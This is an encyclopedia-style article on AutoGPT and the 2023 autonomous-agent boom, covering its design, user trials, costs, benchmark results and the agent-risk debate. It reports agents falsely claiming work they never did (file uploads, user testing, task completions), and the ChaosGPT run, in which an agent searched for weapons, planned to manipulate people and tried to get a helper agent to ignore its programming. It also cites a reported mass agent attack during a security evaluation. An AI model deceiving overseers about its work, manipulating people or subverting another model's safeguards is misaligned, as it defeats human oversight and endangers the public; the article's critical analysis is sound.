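# r/AutoGPT and the spring 2023 boom in autonomous AI agents

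## What AutoGPT was and how it spread in March and April 2023

AutoGPT, originally spelled Auto-GPT, is an open-source program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. It takes a goal from a user, passes it to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, then repeatedly asks the model for a next step and carries it out. People who followed it gathered on Twitter, GitHub, Discord and r/AutoGPT, a Reddit forum (or subreddit) that now covers AI agents in general. An agent, in this sense, is a language model run so that it chooses and takes a series of actions toward a goal.

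OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, on 14 March 2023. Language models produce text in reply to text, and most people at the time used them through chatbots, which answer one prompt and then wait for the next. Someone who wanted help starting a business had to ask for an idea, read the answer, ask for a list of competitors, look them up, and paste the findings back in. The user planned what to do between prompts and carried out every action. Richards wanted a program that would give both jobs to the model.

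### From Entrepreneur-GPT to AutoGPT

Richards, who lived in Edinburgh, graduated in game development from Edinburgh Napier University in 2020, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Toran Bruce Richards*. He said in an OpenUK interview, *A Fireside Chat* (2024), that he had meant to study astrophysics until he saw a SpaceX post advising people who loved physics and computers to study games instead. After university he ran a small business that built real-time simulations for ecological centres and defence contractors. He came to think of a language model's output as a fair imitation of a single "thought", and believed that ordinary programming, especially the kind used in games, could chain such thoughts into a "mind". He also rejected the story that he had built AutoGPT in a month, and said that AutoGPT was the culmination of many earlier projects.

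The first version was called Entrepreneur-GPT and had a narrower purpose. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, describes the aim as giving GPT-4 autonomy to see whether it could thrive in business. On 9 April, the README of Auto-GPT, the introductory page for its code, still described a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". A later version of the README, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* (Significant Gravitas is Richards's company and online name), replaced this with "whatever goal you set". Richards had been telling people on Twitter since 30 March that they could give the program any task, so the 9 April description was already out of date.

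Accounts of the release date disagree by two weeks. Brevis Research's *AutoGPT* (2026), an anonymous compilation that calls for some caution, uses GitHub's records to date the creation of the repository, the online folder that holds the code, to 16 March. Know Your Meme gives the same day for the first release. But Jeremy Kahn's *Fortune* article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) dates the upload to 30 March, the day Richards posted a demonstration video on Twitter. The creation date does not show when the repository became public, so the safest reading is that the project began on or about 16 March and was released to the public on 30 March.

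Richards told OpenUK that he gave the code away because a large company that developed such a program in private would use it to automate expensive jobs and keep the money. Free access, he said, would give individuals the same tool.

### How the loop worked

AutoGPT ran existing language models in a loop. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 essay in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, stressed that the project involved no training and no real advance in machine learning. Richards wrote only the scaffold, the ordinary code that gives a language model tools, memory and a way to keep going. Having a model alternate between reasoning and choosing a tool was also an existing idea, which Latent Space traced to ReAct, a prompt template that researchers had published in 2022.

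The user installed AutoGPT from a command line and supplied a key to OpenAI's API, the paid service through which a program sends text to a model and receives its reply. The user then gave the agent a name, a one-sentence role, and up to five goals. A set of examples on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and demonstrations, includes the original business agent, Entrepreneur-GPT. Its role was to develop and run businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth", and its three goals were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and manage multiple businesses autonomously.

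The scaffold used these answers to assemble a message to GPT-4. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the message contained the goal, a list of commands that the code could run, and as much of the record of earlier reasoning and actions as the token limit allowed. A token is the unit of text by which providers measure and charge for model use, and is about three quarters of a word. The standard GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, which was the most text it could take into account at once.

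GPT-4's reply was divided into fixed fields. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (2023), Han Xiao of Jina AI printed one such step from an agent meant to build a to-do-list website with the programming framework Vue. The "thoughts" field proposed checking whether Vue had any updates, "reasoning" gave the grounds for this, and "plan" listed three steps. The "criticism" field, meant for the model's criticism of its own proposal, contained only the word "None". The reply ended with the next action, which was the command "google" and the search phrase to use.

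The program then waited for the user, who could type "y" to approve the action, "y -N" to approve the next N actions, "n" to quit, or a comment for the model to read. GPT-4 could only produce text, so once the user approved, the program ran the search. It put the result into memory, added it to the next message, and prompted the model again.

In continuous mode, the program ran every action without pausing for approval until the user pressed Ctrl+C. The README advised against using this mode, calling it "potentially dangerous" and warning that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". Latent Space judged that runs in this mode were very likely to go wrong and said that someone had to watch them closely, which removes much of the reason to use it.

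Long runs soon outgrew the model's context window, so AutoGPT needed a separate memory. It could store its records in Pinecone, a database that represents each passage as a list of numbers, with passages of similar meaning close together. Before each call to the model, AutoGPT fetched only the records that seemed relevant. Xiao thought a specialised database was excessive. A plain comparison against 10,000 stored records takes less than a second, while a call to GPT-4 took about ten, and the price of those calls kept most runs far too short to need one.

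The list of commands grew quickly. By mid-April the program could search the web, read and write files, run code, generate images, speak, send tweets and start further copies of the model to take on subtasks. But it had no independent measure of whether an action had brought the goal nearer, so either the same model judged this in its next reply or the user did.

### A run on portfolio allocation

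*Auto-GPT* (Corin, 2023), a 23 April post on Dan Corin's personal site, Thought Eddies, logs the program's loop during his third attempt to get something useful out of it. Corin named the agent Finance-GPT and gave it the role of helping to allocate a financial portfolio. Its goals were to identify stocks and funds to buy, plan the trades needed to reach a target allocation, and keep evaluating the results.

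The first step looked sensible. The model wrote that it needed to know the state of the market, that it would search and then analyse what it found, and that it should avoid relying too heavily on any one source. It then searched Google for "current state of the financial market". After that it searched for the best-performing stocks and funds, downloaded an article from *Forbes*, and repeatedly tried to download the same article again. Corin told it to find some mutual funds that might be worth buying, but it went back to the *Forbes* article.

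Corin restarted with the same goals, intending to intervene sooner. The model produced a five-step plan that began with analysing the current portfolio and later called for executing trades. Its next command was "do_nothing". Corin asked for some tickers, the short codes that identify shares, and got back the identical plan and self-criticism, followed again by "do_nothing". The goals Corin had entered didn't list any holdings, so the model had no current portfolio to analyse, but its output never included a request for one.

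Corin then tried two cooking tasks. For a dinner party, the agent found an article on recipes and searched it for appetizers that were easy and could be prepared in advance, a question the model had made up. The article did not answer that exact question, and the agent got no further, although Corin thought the page had useful material for the actual goal. When given a simpler request, for one healthy recipe, the agent went over the same website several times, then suggested Tuscan vegetable soup and gave a link that did not work. Corin found that AutoGPT could do a lot without accomplishing much, but called it "a cool toy" that offered glimpses of what agents might become.

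This log covers one person's experience on a few small tasks, but it is useful because it separates the plans from the actions, which an onlooker in April 2023 could easily confuse. The written plans were fluent and often reasonable, but the actions that followed mostly made no progress.

### How the news travelled

Most people first saw AutoGPT in short videos and screenshots. The demonstration of 30 March drew modest attention. On 1 April Richards announced that the program could write and execute Python scripts. He wrote in a tweet, reproduced in The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT*, that this "allows it to recursively debug, develop and self-improve". The claim was true only in a limited sense. AutoGPT could write and repair code, perhaps including its own scaffold, but it could not alter GPT-4, which ran on OpenAI's servers.

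On 2 April Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher then at OpenAI, shared the tweet and called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering, or writing instructions for language models. He compared a call to GPT to a single computer instruction, which does very little alone but becomes useful when a programmer strings thousands together. He proposed combining model calls in the same way. Prompts would specify the tools and define the loop, and the program would move data in and out of the context window much as an operating system does with working memory. In a follow-up that The Decoder quoted, he likened a call to a thought instead, and imagined "AutoOrgs" with their own "AutoCEOs" and "AutoCFOs".

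The comparison explains the excitement well, but a machine instruction does the same thing every time and a model call does not. Karpathy knew this, and Latent Space also quotes him as saying that GPT models are unaware of their own limits, such as the finite context window, and that an unlucky output can send them "off the rails". A chain of fifty calls has fifty chances for that to happen, and each call builds on the ones before it.

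Know Your Meme credits Karpathy's tweet with the surge of interest and reports that it got more than 4,700 likes in ten days. Brevis Research gives more weight to the words "self-improve", noting that Richards's tweet of 1 April reached 4.2 million views, while the demonstration two days earlier reached about 40,000. But those view counts date from 2026, and many of the views must have come from people Karpathy sent there, so they cannot settle which of the two mattered more. Some interest certainly preceded Karpathy's tweet, since a user other than Richards had posted the project to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, about an hour earlier.

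On 3 April AutoGPT topped GitHub's worldwide list of trending projects. The next day the technology site Motherboard described it as turning a language model into an "independent agent" that could learn from its mistakes. This overstated its ability to learn, since the model did not change between calls and only the text that the scaffold had stored carried over from one call to the next.

GitHub users can bookmark a project with a star, and AutoGPT's star count itself became news. Know Your Meme recorded more than 33,000 stars by 12 April, when the name also trended on Twitter. Xiao reported 44,000 on 13 April and said they had accumulated in seven days, although the code had been public for about two weeks. An archived copy of the project's page from 14 April, which Brevis Research cites, showed 49,200. Starring a project takes one click and shows interest rather than use. The same copy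 listed 110 contributors to the code, which is better evidence that some people had worked with it.

### BabyAGI and the browser versions

Reporters covering AutoGPT nearly always mentioned a similar project, babyAGI. Its creator, Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital in Seattle, had noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as a startup co-founder, a trend called HustleGPT. He wondered whether GPT-4 could run the entire company, built a prototype and tweeted about it. A friend called it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Nakajima told Kahn he saw only afterwards that the system worked better as an agent for tasks than as a founder. He published the code on 2 April.

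According to its README, BabyAGI ran an endless loop that took the first task from a to-do list, sent it to the model and stored the result. The model then wrote new tasks based on the result and reordered the list by priority. Nakajima's blog post about the prototype, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, explains these steps. GPT-4 wrote the post from the code. In AutoGPT, the model restated its plan at every turn and picked one command for the program to run. The original BabyAGI ran no commands that affected the outside world. If a task called for contacting ten customers, it could only write about contacting them. Other developers later built versions that could act.

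BabyAGI was also short enough for a programmer to read in one short sitting. Latent Space counted fewer than 150 lines in its first version, against 7,300 for AutoGPT. Accounts differ on whether the two programs used LangChain, a popular toolkit for linking prompts together. Kahn wrote that programs of this type relied on it, while Latent Space said that neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI used it. Nakajima's prototype did use LangChain, but he later removed it, which may explain the confusion.

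Both programs ran in a terminal, a window for typed commands that puts off most people who do not program. New Atlas' *The insane promise* describes how its reporter, who had last programmed in the 1980s, got through the installation by pasting each error message into ChatGPT and asking what it meant. Browser versions soon removed the need for a terminal. According to TechTarget's *What is AgentGPT?*, the San Francisco startup Reworkd launched AgentGPT in April. Reworkd introduced it as "an attempt at #AutoGPT directly in the browser". Its first release lacked web browsing and long-term memory, so its agents invented tasks and worked through them without looking anything up. Product Hunt's *Godmode* (2023) lists another browser version, launched on 14 April because, its makers wrote, "the terminal is a suboptimal interface". Aomni offered a third, for research.

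### Where followers met

The announcements and most of the demonstrations were posted on Twitter. The README listed Richards's account for development news and a second account, @En_GPT, which it described as belonging to "the AI itself". The later README directed people with broken installations to Discord, a chat service, or to the question-and-answer board on GitHub.

GitHub also hosted slower discussions alongside the code. Significant Gravitas' *AutoGPT Development Discussions* was for planning the software, and *AutoGPT Ideas Discussions* was for suggesting new features, including support for models that run on a user's own computer. r/AutoGPT was for general discussion. The Hive Index's *About r/AutoGPT*, a directory entry from the forum's later years, describes it as a place to share tools, experiments and real-world uses. It lists requests for solutions as the most common type of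 post, followed by promotion of members' own projects.

People with varied backgrounds and aims introduced themselves in AutoGPT's welcome thread on GitHub Discussions. One had written their first neural network as a small web program in the 1990s and was sponsoring the project after planning to build something similar that same week. Another suggested making money from AutoGPT through ready-made agents. A third, who ran two companies and had too many other projects waiting, hoped AutoGPT could get them all started.

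## What users tried with AutoGPT in 2023 and what they got

AutoGPT's users in 2023 asked it to research products, build small websites, write articles and make money. The successes they posted were short runs that cost little, and they gave few details. Journalists and programmers who tried the program themselves usually found that it stalled or produced something they could not use. Threads from the first months of r/AutoGPT are hard to find, so most of what is known comes from Twitter, GitHub, Hacker News and published reviews.

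### Successes shown on Twitter

Sully Omar posted one of the more persuasive examples on 9 April. He pretended to run a shoe company and asked AutoGPT to research the market for waterproof shoes and report on the pros and cons of the top five competitors. He said the run took eight minutes and cost 10 cents. In *Auto-GPT*, a list of early uses for Digital Trends, Alan Truly adds that the agent found five shoes and looked into whether its sources were trustworthy. Truly thought this was a convenient way to start, but noticed that the report left out cheaper alternatives, which a company planning a new product would need to know.

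Two days earlier, Omar had shown a website that AutoGPT built in under three minutes. New Atlas was less impressed by the websites people were posting, and found that a "whole website" could be a contact form on a coloured background. James Baker used the program to research podcasts and newsletters, a use The Decoder thought would appeal to anyone who produces content. Another demonstration turned recent news into a podcast outline.

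Varun Mayya asked AutoGPT for an app, and the agent found that his computer lacked Node.js, a program it needed to run the code. While he only watched, it searched for instructions, followed a link from a programmers' forum, downloaded and unpacked Node.js, and started a server. Mayya still advised non-programmers against using AutoGPT to write code, since they would not notice its mistakes.

Joshua Browder reported at the end of April that he had given AutoGPT access to his bank account and email and was $217.85 better off. The savings came mainly from cancelled subscriptions and an automated complaint about in-flight Wi-Fi. Browder was chief executive of DoNotPay, the consumer-rights company whose chat service he used for the experiment, and New Atlas suspected that DoNotPay's software had done most of the work.

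A tweet shows one run, without the attempts before it. Mayya's example is good evidence that AutoGPT could sometimes get past an unexpected obstacle, but we can't tell from these posts how often it did.

### What reviewers and other users got

Avram Piltch spent a couple of weeks with AutoGPT and BabyAGI for Tom's Hardware and could not find one practical use that either did well. In his most successful run, AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce a three-page HTML website for an invented web design company, Geek-in-Chief Designs. It filled the home page with made-up claims about a team of experienced developers. Piltch had specified a privacy policy saying that the company collected no user data, but the policy he got listed names, addresses and browsing behaviour that the company might collect.

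He also asked for a tutorial on customising the Windows 11 Start menu. The result placed the Start button in the bottom-left corner, although Windows 11 centres it by default, and confused the menu with Start11, a separate product. BabyAGI's tutorials were slightly better, but it kept rewriting its task list and starting again from the first task.

*New Atlas*'s reporter had the most success with an agent that looked for campfire songs. It chose five and put their lyrics and chords into text files. It then started looking for more songs and browsed music websites for ten or more steps until the reporter stopped it. An agent for designing birthday cards worked for ten minutes and returned the text it had been given with three short bullet points. Another, set to find technology stories, almost immediately got stuck repeating Google searches. Will Knight of *Wired* tried a smaller job, finding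 a public figure's email address, and AutoGPT failed to find the right one.

One user who wanted a list of polo shirts under $40 complained that the software kept generating new tasks that restated the problem and "never actually does anything". The review, collected in Product Hunt's *What do people think of AutoGPT*, was of a browser version listed as "Autogpt by SamurAI" and launched on 17 April, not Richards's original program. Many people encountered AutoGPT through such copies and didn't always distinguish them from the original in their reviews.

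One Reddit user said AutoGPT got stuck in a loop and made them "literally pay for it", and another said it had completed none of their tasks. Chatterjee quotes both in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, an article for Analytics India Magazine, but doesn't name the subreddit, so it is unclear whether the posts came from r/AutoGPT.

Some users did better by giving the program less freedom. In AutoGPT's welcome thread on GitHub, a project manager with 30 years' experience said he got his best results after rewriting the agent's settings to follow his own template of goals, plans, tasks and policies. Even then, the hard part was keeping AutoGPT on the template. Another user in the thread asked it to write an automated trading script. AutoGPT gathered information, created an algorithm and tested it on past data, but always crashed before finishing.

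The most favourable report from a business came from a user of Searchfunder, a forum for people looking for a small company to buy. The user said AutoGPT scanned for businesses that met their criteria, requested information and forwarded confidentiality agreements for signing, but needed careful quality control. They gave no count of errors or hours saved. The work they described was repetitive and had fixed criteria, so it probably suited AutoGPT better than an open-ended goal.

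### Why runs failed

Users complained most often that AutoGPT got stuck in loops. If the scaffold left an earlier search out of the next message, the model had no record of it, so proposing the same search again was a reasonable response. Xiao adds that AutoGPT had few commands, and GPT-4 was not good enough at breaking a problem into steps that those commands could carry out. When the agent could not interpret a website, another Google search was often the only obvious thing left to try. Xiao cites users who left the program running overnight and found it still looping in the morning.

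The song finder had a related fault. It started over after it had already done the job. It relied only on the model's own judgement to decide whether the goal was complete. Piltch had guarded against this by listing "stop" among his goals.

Errors also accumulated. During Piltch's website run, the model proposed uploading the files to a server, although he had given it no server login and knew of no upload command. No upload took place, but the model's next reply treated it as fact, referring to "our successes with FTP(S) transfer" (FTP is a standard way of uploading files). Similarly, during the Windows tutorial run, the model proposed testing the draft on a group of users. Piltch approved, and about ten seconds later the model reported having refined the text in response to their feedback, although there were no users.

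A model that seems reliable in a single chatbot exchange can still fail most long tasks when it runs as an agent, because each step is another chance to make an error. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, errors are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the run, the chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.95^50, or about 8%. At 99% per step, it is about 61%. These figures are only illustrative, since real agents can recover from some mistakes.

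A person watching could have caught many of these errors. AutoGPT by default stopped for approval and accepted comments, so Piltch overstated the problem when he complained that users had no chance to intervene until the whole list of tasks was done. He was right that it didn't prompt users for missing information, whereas a human designer would have asked what Geek-in-Chief Designs did.

The limited context window made the results of long research tasks worse. A Twitter user called loopuleasa asked AutoGPT "What is life?" and reported that it read about 660,000 characters of articles in an hour. At roughly four characters to a token, that is 165,000 tokens, about forty times the window of GPT-3.5, the model used for this run. By the time the model wrote its answer, the window could have held only fragments or summaries of the articles. The answer surveyed biology, philosophy and physics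 and concluded that each had its own perspective.

The browser version got stuck on the polo shirts because it split tasks poorly. A program that divides a problem has to recognise when a piece is small enough to do directly, and Xiao lists this among the things GPT-4 did badly. "Find polo shirts under $40" needs one search and some reading, but the browser version kept dividing it into new tasks that restated the old one. Users of the original program had a milder form of this problem. One commenter on Hacker News found that agents searched the web even for trivial questions and took ten minutes to reach an answer that ChatGPT would have given in one reply.

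Even a successful run left the user with little to reuse for later tasks. In Xiao's example, a user pays AutoGPT to find a Christmas recipe and then wants one for Thanksgiving. Only the holiday has changed, but the user has to pay for the whole search again because AutoGPT could not save the steps as a reusable procedure. Chatterjee suggests this may also have caused the loops. That seems mistaken, since a program can fail to save its steps from one task without repeating steps within the next.

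Results also depended on the model. OpenAI had a waiting list for GPT-4's API, and many people ran AutoGPT on the older, weaker GPT-3.5 while they waited. One Hacker News user got access a few days after applying with a link to their open-source project, but Loopuleasa was still waiting in mid-April. People who reviewed AutoGPT that spring were therefore often using quite different models.

### What a run cost

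Xiao put the price of a small task at $14.40. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens sent to GPT-4 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens it produced. Xiao assumed that every step filled the 8,000-token window, with 80% going to input and 20% to output:

- 6,400 input tokens cost $0.192.
- 1,600 output tokens cost $0.096.
- One step therefore cost $0.288, and 50 steps cost $14.40.

Xiao's arithmetic is correct, but his assumptions raise the total. The sample step he printed contains about 120 words, or 160 tokens, a tenth of the output he allowed for. Early steps also had little history to send back to the model. A step with 3,000 tokens in and 200 out would have cost 10.2 cents, so 50 such steps would have cost $5.10. Chatterjee quotes a Hacker News user who complained of having wasted $10, which falls between the two estimates.

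None of this brings the price down to the ten cents that Omar's shoe research cost. Ten cents would have paid for about one modest step on GPT-4, and his agent had to search, open several pages and write a report. It almost certainly did most of this on GPT-3.5, which then cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens. Ten cents bought 50,000 tokens, enough for a dozen or more steps.

New Atlas' song finder made 94 requests for about 45 cents. New Atlas attributed the low cost to the small size of the requests, but half a cent bought only about 160 tokens of GPT-4 input, too few to hold the agent's goals and list of commands. Most of the requests must have gone to a cheaper model, which AutoGPT could use alongside GPT-4. *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, in The New Atlantis, reports spending less than 20 cents on a couple of hours of testing before asking AutoGPT to find a restaurant in Lyon. Most cheap runs probably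 used the weaker model.

### Formal tests in 2023

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) measured how much the choice of model mattered by keeping AutoGPT's way of working and changing the model inside it. The tests used two simulated environments. WebShop is a copy of an online store with more than a million products from Amazon, where the agent has to buy an item that matches a description, including its options and price. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in text, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

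On the first 50 WebShop tasks, AutoGPT bought the right item 24% of the time with GPT-4, 14% with Anthropic's Claude and 12% with GPT-3.5. A smaller model trained for this kind of shopping managed 22.7%. GPT-4's lead was much larger on 134 ALFWorld games, where AutoGPT succeeded 48.5% of the time with GPT-4, 8.2% with Claude and 7.5% with GPT-3.5, against 30.6% for a specially trained model. With GPT-3.5, the agent recorded a completed task in 86.6% of the games, so most of its completions were false. Vicuna, an open model, scored zero in both environments, on WebShop because it could not produce replies in the required format.

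Yang and colleagues also tried adding suggestions from the specially trained models to AutoGPT's prompt. With five suggestions per step, GPT-4's success rate on WebShop rose to 32%. In ALFWorld, the suggestions were often repetitive. With one per step, the success rate of GPT-4, which was much better at ignoring bad suggestions, rose slightly to 51.5%, while GPT-3.5's fell to 3%.

The researchers concluded that AutoGPT had shown its potential for practical use. The ALFWorld result gives some support for this, but AutoGPT's lead over the trained model on WebShop was about one purchase in 50. Both environments also offered a small set of actions, and the researchers had to include worked examples of how to use them because instructions alone gave poor results. *AutoGen* (2023), a paper introducing a rival framework, reports difficulty getting AutoGPT to follow the instructions for another set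 of browser tasks.

In November, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) set a harder test of 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but take several steps to answer. One asks for the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on acne patients, listed on a US government website. Each question has one short answer, so a program can mark it. Level 1 questions generally need no more than five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number. Craig Swift, a co-author, worked at AutoGPT.

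| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |

AutoGPT's 0.4% score at Level 2 means it answered one of 245 questions correctly. GPT-4 without tools scored higher at that level and answered in seconds, while AutoGPT took almost 12 minutes. The comparison with GPT-4 using plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web or run code, is less fair because the researchers chose suitable plugins by hand for each question, while AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. Mialon and colleagues called AutoGPT's results disappointing even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, although their table shows AutoGPT scoring higher there.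 They suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings partly caused its poor results, and said it needed another evaluation.

### The defence of AutoGPT

Richards's project was never presented as a finished product. The README was headed "An Autonomous GPT-4 Experiment" and warned that the newest code might often be broken. By that description, many of the reviews criticized a prototype for being unfinished. But readers had some reason to expect a working assistant, because the same page described GPT-4 as "running fully autonomously" and said that the program could pursue any goal the user set.

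Supporters mostly accepted the criticism and expected better models to fix the problems. Despite his complaints, Piltch thought the concept was solid and that agents would improve as language models did. The Hacker News user who had wasted $10 expected AutoGPT to be amazing "in a year or so". Another commenter on the site disagreed and argued that GPT models have no goals or plans of their own, and that prompting them to write some was a "hacky fix" that would never be reliable enough for consistent use.

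Later GAIA scores suggest that the supporters were right, though not about the timing. *Eliza* (2025), a January paper on another agent framework, reports an average of 5% for AutoGPT and 49% for the best system in its comparison. By October 2025, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had correctly answered 64.8% of the 165 public questions. Like AutoGPT, that agent was a language model inside a scaffold, and the same scaffold scored 49.7% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

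## ChaosGPT and the debate over agent risk

Supporters expected better models to fix AutoGPT's faults, and some people found that prospect frightening. An agent that could run a business without supervision could presumably also pursue a harmful goal without it. Within a week of AutoGPT's public release, a user had told it to destroy humanity.

### The ChaosGPT run

On 5 April 2023, a YouTube channel named ChaosGPT posted a video of AutoGPT at work. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the user described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it five goals: to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate people, and attain immortality. The user also turned on continuous mode, so the program carried out each action without waiting for approval.

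The model's first proposal was to find the most destructive weapons available to humans, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023). The program searched Google and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The model then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

Later the program started a helper agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. The main agent wrote a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming, but the helper still refused, so the main agent went back to searching Google by itself.

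The model's output also included a longer-term plan. The agent would need more power to obtain a weapon like the Tsar Bomba, and it could gain that power by manipulating people on Twitter, as long as it did so legally. In one of its two tweets, the agent asked what would happen "if I got my hands on one". In the other, it called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and said that someone had to eliminate them. The account had 19 followers when Vice covered the run, but Know Your Meme recorded more than 400 likes for the second tweet and 119,000 views for the video within a week.

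The Decoder says that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5. The video's description mentioned only OpenAI's API. Vice names a model only for the helper, so the main agent may have used a stronger one, but AutoGPT could use GPT-3.5 for both. GPT-3.5 is the best-supported answer, and it is plausible because many users were still waiting for access to GPT-4. If ChaosGPT did use GPT-3.5, its run is weak evidence of what GPT-4 would have done with the same goals.

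ChaosGPT showed that someone will give an agent a goal like destroying humanity as soon as the software allows it. It showed no ability to reach that goal, since none of its steps brought it closer to obtaining a weapon. Its menacing prose isn't evidence of malice, because the user's prompt described a villain and the model wrote in character. Vice went too far in writing that the AI "believes" nuclear war is the easiest route to extinction, since the model had searched for destructive weapons and built on the results.

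### How people reacted

A member of AutoGPT's Discord server posted the video with the comment "This is not funny". Vice's reporter disagreed because the agent had produced only two tweets.

The argument was sharper among people interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. One person wanted the user prosecuted and thought that laughing at the agent's failure set a bad example. Another replied that late-night comedians would mock any politician who proposed a ban before something bad had happened. A third found the video reassuring because the agent planned even worse than expected. A fourth, who had been imagining elaborate ways for an AI to go wrong by accident, was shaken to realise that "some idiot" would simply tell it to destroy the world.

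The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* made the same point more formally. ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to use dangerous weapons, but if someone builds an AI that can cause severe harm, only one person has to tell it to do so. The Center connected this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which any member of a group can act alone, so the least cautious member decides for everyone. Suppose a million people have access to such an AI, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them misuses it that year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

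### The agent overhang

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a regular survey of AI news, thought ChaosGPT at least partly answered the question of why an AI would want to destroy humanity: people would tell it to. He nevertheless welcomed AutoGPT. In April 2023 he called it harmless for now, and argued that building weak agents early was the best way to avoid what he called an "agent overhang". This is the danger that models grow very capable before anyone turns them into agents, so that strong agents arrive suddenly. His argument runs as follows:

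1. A language model such as GPT-4 is not an agent by default, and one might hope to keep it that way.
2. This hope fails if people insist on wrapping models in code that turns them into agents, as they were already doing.
3. Since agents are coming anyway, people should build them from today's models. Agents will then improve gradually, instead of making their first appearance with a much stronger model inside.
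4. Gradual improvement gives people "fire alarms", or early failures that reveal a danger while they can still correct it.

One commenter objected that AutoGPT itself was the only evidence that people would not hold back, and that nobody had seriously asked them to. AI safety researchers had offered little resistance, and those who worked on policy were not calling for a ban. This is a fair criticism of Mowshowitz's wording, but restraint would have been hard to organise. Richards and Nakajima published their programs within days of each other, and anyone with an API key could have written another.

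The best reason to take an overhang seriously is also that scaffolds are easy to write. Much of AutoGPT's trouble came from the model inside it, and developers can quickly put a better model into an existing scaffold. If nobody had built agents in 2023, the code would have been no harder to write a few years later, when the models were much stronger.

The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that people will respond to the alarms, which Mowshowitz himself doubted. He predicted that testers would find behaviour in GPT-5-level models that everyone had previously considered a reason not to release them, and that the companies would add some safeguards, loosen their standards and release the models anyway.

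Mowshowitz therefore wanted people to say in advance what would worry them. Amjad Masad, head of the coding company Replit, had proposed making money as the ultimate test for an agent, and Mowshowitz asked whether an agent that earned unlimited profits by itself would be a good warning sign. He also sketched an experiment in which researchers would tell an agent to collect as much gold as possible in an online game, let it buy extra accounts with the gold, and watch whether it tried to take over the game. He noted that an agent capable of this could also talk to human players, so the experiment would not be entirely safe.

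The kind of alarm he had in mind came in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

### Whether AutoGPT was a real agent

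Sarah Constantin (2023), in *Why I am not an AI doomer*, agreed that a sufficiently powerful, goal-driven AI would threaten humanity's survival and probably be impossible to stop. But she did not expect one in the 2020s, and thought it unlikely in the 2030s. Programs like AutoGPT lacked two things she thought such an AI would need.

One was a causal model of the world. To pursue a goal, an agent has to work out what would happen if it acted, and knowing which things usually occur together is not enough for that. A commenter gave the example of wind and swaying trees, which always appear together. Someone who could only watch would struggle to prove which causes which.

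Constantin also thought that a dangerous agent would need a goal that survives changes in its concepts. A chess engine trained on one way of recording positions generally can't play from another, even though the game is the same. An agent acting in the real world would keep revising its concepts, and would have to recognise its old goal in terms of the new ones.

Mowshowitz conceded that AutoGPT lacked stable goals and that this might be a fatal weakness. But he thought that scaffolds could make goals about as stable as a human's, once enough people had tinkered with them for a few years. He couldn't see how a model could have a working picture of the world without understanding causality, so he expected that understanding to come as models improved. He was most confident in disagreeing with Constantin's argument that the financial incentives to solve these problems were not very strong.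 He thought real agents would be so valuable that many people would try.

Constantin later revised her view of the industry's incentives, and in *Rethinking AI* she no longer stood by her essay as written. She had assumed that the industry was too cliquish and lazy to fund difficult, unfashionable work, and had overlooked how a large reward selects for people willing to do it. A $675 million investment in the robotics company Figure AI helped change her mind, because she had expected investors to avoid robotics. She still believed that there was something special about goal-seeking in humans and other mammals that current models lacked.

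Part of this dispute is about the word "agent". One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that it is useful to treat a program as an agent if knowing its goal helps to predict what it will do. AutoGPT passes this test only weakly. Someone who knew the goals of Corin's Finance-GPT could have predicted its five-step plan, but not the "do_nothing" commands that followed. How reliably a program moves toward its goal matters more for judging risk than whether it is called an agent, and in 2023 AutoGPT was very unreliable.

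### Goals and plans in English

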